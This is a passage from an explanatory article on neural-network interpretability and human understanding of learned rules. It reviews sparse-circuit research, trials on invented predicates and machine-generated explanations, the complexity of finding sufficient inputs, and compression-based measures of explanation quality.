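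Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, using 26.77 million nonzero weights. After further training of those weights, the model's loss was 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. This comparison excludes the text used to train GPT-2 originally.

On two of four tasks, the circuits from the model trained from scratch also failed the necessity test, since removing them barely affected performance or even improved it. The circuits from the rewritten GPT-2 passed on all four. But the model trained from scratch is a weak test of the original method, because it had about 32% of its weights left, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, and no limit on how many units could be active.

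Yan and colleagues also applied the decomposition to only one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. The new units are weighted sums, so they can make the existing computation easier to trace but add no new level of features. Some units have a recognisable meaning. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

### Limiting activity instead of weights

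Limiting how many neurons can be active at once is another way to make a network sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

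Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat" after the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Early neurons respond to individual words, others to a character's hunger, and later ones raise the scores of verbs. Across 15 more examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits cover a whole task.

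Sparse attention is easier to add to an existing large model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model to use as few links between tokens as possible. The model kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer edges. Having fewer links makes it easier to see where information moves, but the MLP layers that compute many of the features are as dense as before.

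Removing weights doesn't always simplify a network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in pruned image models contained a slightly larger share of the attention heads and MLP units than circuits in the dense original, even with 90% of the weights removed. Those models still kept one weight in 10, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models keep one in 1,000 and were trained under that restriction.

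Ordinary networks may also be easier to understand than people think. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from plain MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The article also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions of neurons can be guaranteed to be complete.

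## Whether people can still understand a layered model

An intermediate concept shortens a model's description, but it also gives the reader something new to learn. Suppose a program defines "grandparent" using only "father" and "mother". A flat version needs four rules, one for each combination of the two. With an intermediate concept, three are enough:

- If A is the father of B, then inv1(A, B).
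- If A is the mother of B, then inv1(A, B).
- If inv1(A, C) and inv1(C, B), then A is a grandparent of B.

For great-grandparents, the flat version has eight rules and the layered version still has three. But a reader of the layered version has to work out that inv1 means "parent". Someone who reads only the first rule for inv1 may take inv1 to mean "father", and will then recognise only one of the four kinds of grandparent and one of the eight kinds of great-grandparent. The share of cases they miss grows with every level built on inv1. In the flat version, misreading one rule affects only the cases that rule covers.

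### Named and unnamed concepts

Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg have run several trials on how well people understand logic programs. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017) defines a program's comprehensibility as how many new cases people classify correctly after studying the program briefly, without looking at it again. The researchers compared programs that contained invented predicates, such as inv1, with programs that didn't.

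Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported in 2018 that comprehension depended on how complex the program was and whether it contained anonymous predicate symbols. A shorter program can therefore lose some of its advantage if its intermediate concepts have meaningless labels. The researchers also measured how long people spent studying a definition and whether they could give it a suitable name. These measures reflect the difficulty of an unnamed concept better than accuracy does, because a person may apply a predicate called inv1 correctly by following its rules without noticing that it means "parent".

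Learning systems usually leave the predicates they invent for the reader to name. According to *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), this can make long programs much harder to understand and reuse. A designer could prepare names in advance, but would have to know which predicates the system would invent and how many arguments each would take. The paper instead uses language models to name the predicates after learning. In most of the cases tested, this worked without examples or background information.

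These names are guesses, like LILO's function names, and a wrong one can cause the kind of mistake that names are supposed to prevent. If a language model called inv1 "father", the name would fit the first rule, and a reader who trusted it might not check the second.

### When explanations help and when they harm

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it only if people who study what the system has learned do better at the task than people who study the examples alone.

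Muggleton and colleagues tested whether Metagol, the system that invents predicates by filling in templates, could meet this standard. Their participants could not learn a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the definition Metagol had learned from examples. This is good evidence that people can use a machine-learned definition of something they would not have discovered themselves. The study doesn't show how much the intermediate concepts helped, because it only compared having a definition with having none.

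Explanations can also make people worse at a task. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier trial in which people learned a simple two-player game with text and pictures based on machine-learned rules. Some of these explanations improved their play, but others made them play significantly worse than people who had learned without help. When the rules were long, people picked up only some of them and ended up with an incomplete strategy.

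The researchers explain this with what they call a cognitive window. On this account, an explanation does harm if it describes a program too complex for people to search for in their heads. It also has no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem in the obvious way. To measure complexity, they count the programs a learner would have to choose between:

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

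Here n is the number of rules, m the number of rule templates, p the number of available predicates, and j the number of conditions in each rule. Each rule follows one of the m templates and has 1 + j places for predicates. The maximum number of programs people can consider varies from group to group, so researchers have to estimate it from experiments.

### Learning the simpler concept first

The formula predicts that knowing an intermediate concept makes it easier to learn concepts that build on it. Ai and colleagues tested this with sorting. Merge sort puts a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. Metagol needs three rules to define sorting if merging is available as a concept, and five if it isn't. Knowing how to merge also raises the number of predicates that a rule might use from six to eight. With two templates and two conditions per rule, the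 formula gives about 1.1 billion possible programs for someone who knows merging and 15 trillion for someone who doesn't.

The participants were recruited online and had no programming background. They had to arrange pieces of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. In the merging exercises, they combined two rows that were already in order. In the sorting exercises, they started with six to ten pieces in no particular order.

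Half the participants learned merging first, and the other half learned sorting first. Some participants in each half also received explanations, based on Metagol's rules for merging, that showed the comparisons and the reason for each choice. Everyone took the sorting test at the end. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect answer.

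The study recruited 124 people but analysed only the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, which left 19 or 20 in each group. People who had learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task.

The result fits the prediction, but memory could also explain part of it. The sorting test always came last, so people who had practised sorting first learned merging in between, and their sorting practice was less fresh. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out such effects.

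The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of 24 sorting procedures. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort in training and nine did in the test. This increase is the most direct sign that people reused the intermediate concept, although their merge-sort answers were not significantly better than their other answers.

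In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number of people using something like quicksort rose from seven to 13. Their quicksort-like answers scored 0.83 on average, and their other answers 0.73. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations helped people find an efficient strategy. But quicksort divides a list around a chosen element and does no merging, so it is hard to see how learning to merge would lead to it.

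### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these trials came from templates that experts wrote for each task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. Hopper, a logic-learning system, learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits as five small programs, each building on earlier ones. Language models then described the programs in plain English and gave the predicates intuitive names.

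The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If eight components could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. Participants learned this in three stages that followed the structure of the programs. They first identified components that supplied power to only one light bulb, then divided the possible faults into two groups, and finally chose the best test. Afterwards they solved 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

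The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

Ai and colleagues also analyzed the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Of these, the people who had read the experts' explanations did considerably better on circuits than those who had read none (p = 0.046) and those who had read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation in a new trial.

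Three language models also rated the explanations and preferred the automatically generated ones to the hand-made templates from earlier trials, even though some of those templates had helped people learn. For one of the three stages, the researchers had to pass over other highly rated explanations because they didn't account for the circuit's structure. So high ratings from language models are weak evidence that an explanation is correct or useful. The generated explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much less capable than those of late 2026, so newer models might write better ones.

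The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of naming, because the language models' explanations differed from the experts' in length and organisation as well as in the words for the intermediate concepts.

### Asking a computer which inputs mattered

People can ask a computer which inputs were enough to produce a particular answer, instead of tracing the model's calculations themselves. A set of inputs is enough if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same answer, whatever the values of the other inputs. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing types of model by how hard such questions are to answer.

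For most additive models, a computer can easily find a smallest sufficient set of inputs, meaning a smallest set that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a model approves a loan if the total score is at least 0, and an applicant scores 5. Changing the applicant's four inputs to their worst values would lower the score by 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. If all four can change, the score could fall to −8. Fixing the first input raises this minimum to −2, and fixing the second as well raises it to 2. The first two inputs are therefore sufficient, and no single input is. Fixing the inputs with the largest possible effects first, until the decision can no longer change, always finds a smallest sufficient set.

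Other questions are harder. The table below covers yes-or-no decisions based on inputs that each have a few possible values. "Easy" means that some method can answer the question in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong.

| Question | Additive model | Decision tree | Neural network |
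|---|---|---|---|
| Are these inputs sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If the other inputs vary, how often does the answer stay the same? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Can this input ever change the answer? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) is the source of the results for additive models. The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because an additive model has a separate curve for each input. Suppose four yes-or-no inputs are worth 10 points each, a fifth is worth 1 point, and the model answers yes at 20 points or more. The first four can add up to 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so the extra point never changes the answer, even though a plot of the fifth input shows an effect. To tell whether an input like this matters, a computer has to find out if any combination of the others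 brings the total to just below the cut-off. With 30 other yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion combinations.

Counting how often an answer stays the same is easier for a tree than for an additive model. A tree's leaves already divide the input space into regions, so a computer can go through the leaves and add up the cases in each one. An additive model has no such list, and many different combinations of inputs can lead to the same total.

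Bassan and colleagues suggest rounding each input's contribution and dividing continuous inputs into a limited number of intervals as a practical way to make additive models easier to explain. For example, if 30 inputs each contribute a whole number of points between −10 and 10, the total has at most 601 possible values. A computer can then add the inputs one at a time and count how many combinations lead to each total.

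For continuous inputs, the shape of the curves matters too. To find a sufficient set, a computer needs the lowest and highest points of each curve. It can calculate these directly for splines, but in a neural additive model each curve comes from a network with its own layers. Bassan and colleagues prove that these points can be hard to find even with a single input, because the network can decode one number into many yes-or-no values. A reader looking at a plot may miss this, because the plot samples the curve at a limited number of points.

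Neural networks without the additive structure are at least as hard to explain on every question in the table. Barceló and colleagues also found theoretical evidence that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. But layers alone don't make sufficiency hard to check. If a rule system uses each input and each concept in only one place, a computer can work from the bottom up to find which values each concept could still take. The answer is certain if only one value remains at the top.

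The shortcut of treating concepts separately fails when they share inputs. For example, the concepts "x₁ and x₂" and "not x₁ and x₃" can each be true, but not at the same time, and a separate check of each would miss this. Reuse makes a layered model compact but harder to analyse.

These results describe how hard an answer is to compute in the worst case and don't measure how well people understand it. A sufficient set with 40 inputs may be easy to compute but too large to be useful.

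### Do shorter descriptions suit human readers?

Gauderis and colleagues offer a way to decide whether an intermediate concept is worth including in an explanation. In a framework from May 2026 called compositional interpretability, they look for the shortest explanation that is faithful to the model. An explanation is faithful if someone could use it to reconstruct what each part of the model does, within a chosen margin of error. This is stricter than requiring only the right outputs, because it would rule out a pruned circuit that reaches the right answer by a shortcut the full model doesn't use.

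They divide the length of an explanation into three costs:

length = connections + parts + interpretation.

The first two are the cost of describing how the parts fit together and what each part computes. Gauderis and colleagues call these the representation complexity, and a computer can measure them. The third is the cost of relating the parts to concepts that the reader already has, so it varies from person to person. Rewriting a model in simpler parts improves the explanation only if

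saving in representation ≥ increase in interpretation.

For example, naming "a or b" as h₁ shortened Seidl's rules from 36 symbols to 22, using the number of symbols as a rough measure of length. The name is worthwhile if learning it takes the reader no more effort than reading the 14 symbols it removes. If a is "cat" and b is "dog", the reader can easily learn h₁ as "common pet". If a and b have nothing in common, learning h₁ may take more effort than it saves. Naming h₃ did not reduce the number of symbols, so by this rule it is worthwhile only if the new version is no harder to interpret.

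Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that compression and human understanding often go together, because the patterns a model uses to solve a task tend to be patterns that people also use. They also prove that compression always improves an explanation if the measure of length ranks models in order of difficulty for the reader. But that condition assumes most of what a human trial would have to show. Confirming it requires testing readers, and the framework comes with no such trial.

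The existing trials support counting the effort of interpretation separately from the length of the rules. Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on whether symbols were anonymous as well as on the program's complexity. Rule length alone would not capture the effect of anonymous symbols, because "inv1" and "parent" are about equally long.

The sorting trial is harder to fit into the framework. Metagol's rules for merging and sorting total six, while its rules for sorting without a separate merging concept total five. The layered version is therefore slightly longer, and the benefit comes from learning it in stages. Both halves of the participants also studied the same material, so its total length can't explain why one half did better. A single length for a whole explanation doesn't reflect the order in which a person learns its parts.

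People don't necessarily prefer short rules either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes experiments in which people saw pairs of short and long rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and cities, and judged which rule in each pair was more plausible. In the mushroom data, a short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. A longer one requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule covers more than 2,100 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

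Across five such experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred longer ones. However, someone may find the longer mushroom rule more plausible but understand it less well and make more mistakes when using it. Their paper cites an earlier study in which people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. The rules in the five experiments were also flat, so they provide little evidence about intermediate concepts.

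A short description can also be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeat a joke about route directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. These directions are much shorter than a list of turns, but the driver has to do arithmetic and recall some history at every junction. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing capacity. They suggest that a measure designed for readers with limited capacity might describe people better.
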